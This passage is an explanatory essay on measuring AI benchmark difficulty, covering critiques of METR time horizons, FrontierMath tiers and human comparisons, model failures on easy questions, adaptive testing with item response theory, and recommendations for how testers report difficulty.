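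Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly exceed what models can do in real work. The evidence is data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

These extrapolations convert scores on an index of many benchmarks into human time, and are not METR's own measurements. METR also says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. Naam discusses another objection, that some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon. The exact ratios are doubtful, but the comparison is still good evidence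 against applying METR's horizons directly to office work.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so extending the scale doesn't remove the earlier uncertainty.

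### FrontierMath's tiers

Many benchmarks use a few broad levels instead of a continuous scale. In FrontierMath, Tier 1 is roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 graduate level and Tier 3 research level. A harder fourth tier came later. When the benchmark appeared in November 2024, expert mathematicians assessed each problem's difficulty rating (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). None of the six models tested in that paper solved more than 2% of the problems.

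Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to test people on 23 of the problems. About 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts formed eight teams, which had four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the teams combined solved about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five problems (22%), all of which at least one team also solved. This overlap is what we would expect if problems that are harder for people are also harder for the model, but five problems is a small sample.

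Tier 3 problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI therefore calculated success in each tier and reweighted the tiers to match the full benchmark, which raised the teams' average to about 30%. It did not publish the human scores for each tier, but they can be roughly estimated from the averages before and after reweighting. If the teams did equally well on Tiers 1 and 2, they solved about 45% of those problems and 8% of Tier 3.

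The same reweighting predicted that o4-mini would solve about 37% of the full benchmark, but it solved 19%. Epoch AI suggests that the easier problems in the competition may have been easier than others with the same tier label. The competition also had only three Tier 2 problems, which made up 40% of the reweighted score, so solving one more or one fewer of them would change the prediction by 13 points. A tier label is a poor basis for predicting results on other problems when the tier is broad and the sample is this small.

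When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems in between, but these changes can't account for most of a rise this large.

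Over those months, the tier stayed about as hard for people but almost stopped being hard for the best models. A claim that models can't do research-level problems should therefore include a date. Once several models have nearly completed a tier, it also can't be used to rank them, even if they differ widely on harder problems.

### Failures on easy questions

A model that solves nearly all the hard questions in a test can still fail easy ones. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) introduced ConsisEval, a test that pairs each easy question with a harder one and measures how often a model that solves the harder question also solves the easy one. GPT-4 scored highest, at 92.2%, so it failed the easy question in about one of every 13 pairs where it solved the harder one. The causes of such failures included irrelevant information and misread questions. More capable models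 were usually more consistent.

These failures could be occasional slips rather than signs that GPT-4 found the easy questions harder. A model that solves easy questions 92% of the time, whether or not it solves the hard ones, would get the same score. Testing each pair repeatedly would separate such slips from cases where the model really does find the easy question harder.

Current models still fail some simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The set consists of 136 original questions and three variations of each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

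When models had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and the related questions in a group, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Part of this drop is expected, because a model with 97% accuracy would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time if its errors were independent. The lower figure therefore isn't evidence of a separate weakness, but it is more relevant to someone who needs every answer to be right.

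The researchers also chose the questions partly because models failed them. At least one of five models had answered each original question wrong at least once in four attempts, and reviewers had to agree that a failure would look absurd. The results establish that such failures exist, but they don't measure how common failures are among easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A scale of reasoning difficulty doesn't measure how hard a picture is to read.

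### Choosing the next question by difficulty

Adaptive testing relies on the order of difficulty more than any fixed test does, because it uses estimated difficulty to choose each question. Exams for people have long used the method, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* applied it to language models in 2025. A computer first estimates the difficulty and discrimination of every question from earlier models' results. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes what happens when a new model takes the test:

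1. The program starts with an estimate of the model's ability.
2. It selects the unused question that would provide the most information at that ability.
3. It marks the model's answer and updates the estimate.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has asked enough questions.

For a question with discrimination *a* and a probability of success P at the current ability estimate, the information is

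I = a²P(1 − P)

For a model with an estimated ability of 0, three invented questions compare as follows:

| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 27% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

The program picks question 2 because it separates stronger models from weaker ones more sharply than question 1 does, even though question 1 matches the model's ability exactly. Question 3 would reveal very little because it is so hard that the model will almost certainly fail.

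A test can need far fewer questions when their difficulty matches the model's ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√(total information). With a discrimination of 1, 16 questions that the model has a 50% chance of solving provide total information of 4, for a standard error of 0.5. Reaching the same precision with questions it has a 95% chance of solving would take about 84 questions.

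But the method assumes that the questions have the same order of difficulty for the new model as for the earlier ones. On a scale fitted to both M and N, B is easier than E. If M is given B early and fails, the program lowers its estimate of M's ability and switches to easier questions. It may never give M question E, which M solves 80% of the time. A fixed test with all five questions would at least show that the order of difficulty is different for M.

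Adaptive testing also needs recent difficulty estimates. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* considers a new model that is stronger than all the models used to estimate difficulty. The program soon gives the new model questions that none of the earlier models solved, and the old results can't rank those questions by difficulty. The paper proposes updating the estimates regularly with results from newer models.

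Testers also can't rank models by their share of correct answers, because stronger models are given harder questions. Two models with very different abilities can both answer half their questions correctly. Testers have to compare ability estimates instead, and these are only as accurate as the difficulty scale they are based on.

### What to report

Testers who arrange a test by difficulty should first state how they measured difficulty and how they obtained each label. "Human time" is an incomplete description if 29% of the times are values assigned by an expert and the rest come from a few successful attempts. If the test uses tiers, they should state who assigned them and whether the reviewers considered background knowledge, length or how likely a solver is to find the necessary idea.

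The report should also describe the reference population and date its results. METR's human testers are professionals with about five years of experience on average, but they are new to the project, so someone familiar with the code would probably be faster. When difficulty is estimated from models' answers, the list of models matters just as much, because a question that every model failed in mid-2025 may be easy for the models of late 2026.

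Results should cover every level, including the easy ones, and give the number of questions at each. *SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark with four tiers from easy to very hard, lists models' scores by tier within each subject. It also warns that the tiers are not calibrated across subjects, so a "hard" question in one may be easier than a "medium" question in another. If a model attempts each question several times, testers should also report how many questions it always, sometimes and never solves, as METR did for GPT-5.

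Finally, testers should order the same results by a second difficulty measure and check whether the conclusion changes. This takes little extra work once every model has attempted every question. METR's tasks, for example, could be sorted by Rasch difficulty as well as by human time. For M and N, the report would give the scores under both orders, with all ten pass rates beside them. Readers could then see that N's lead when the questions are ordered by steps comes entirely from M's failure on question B.
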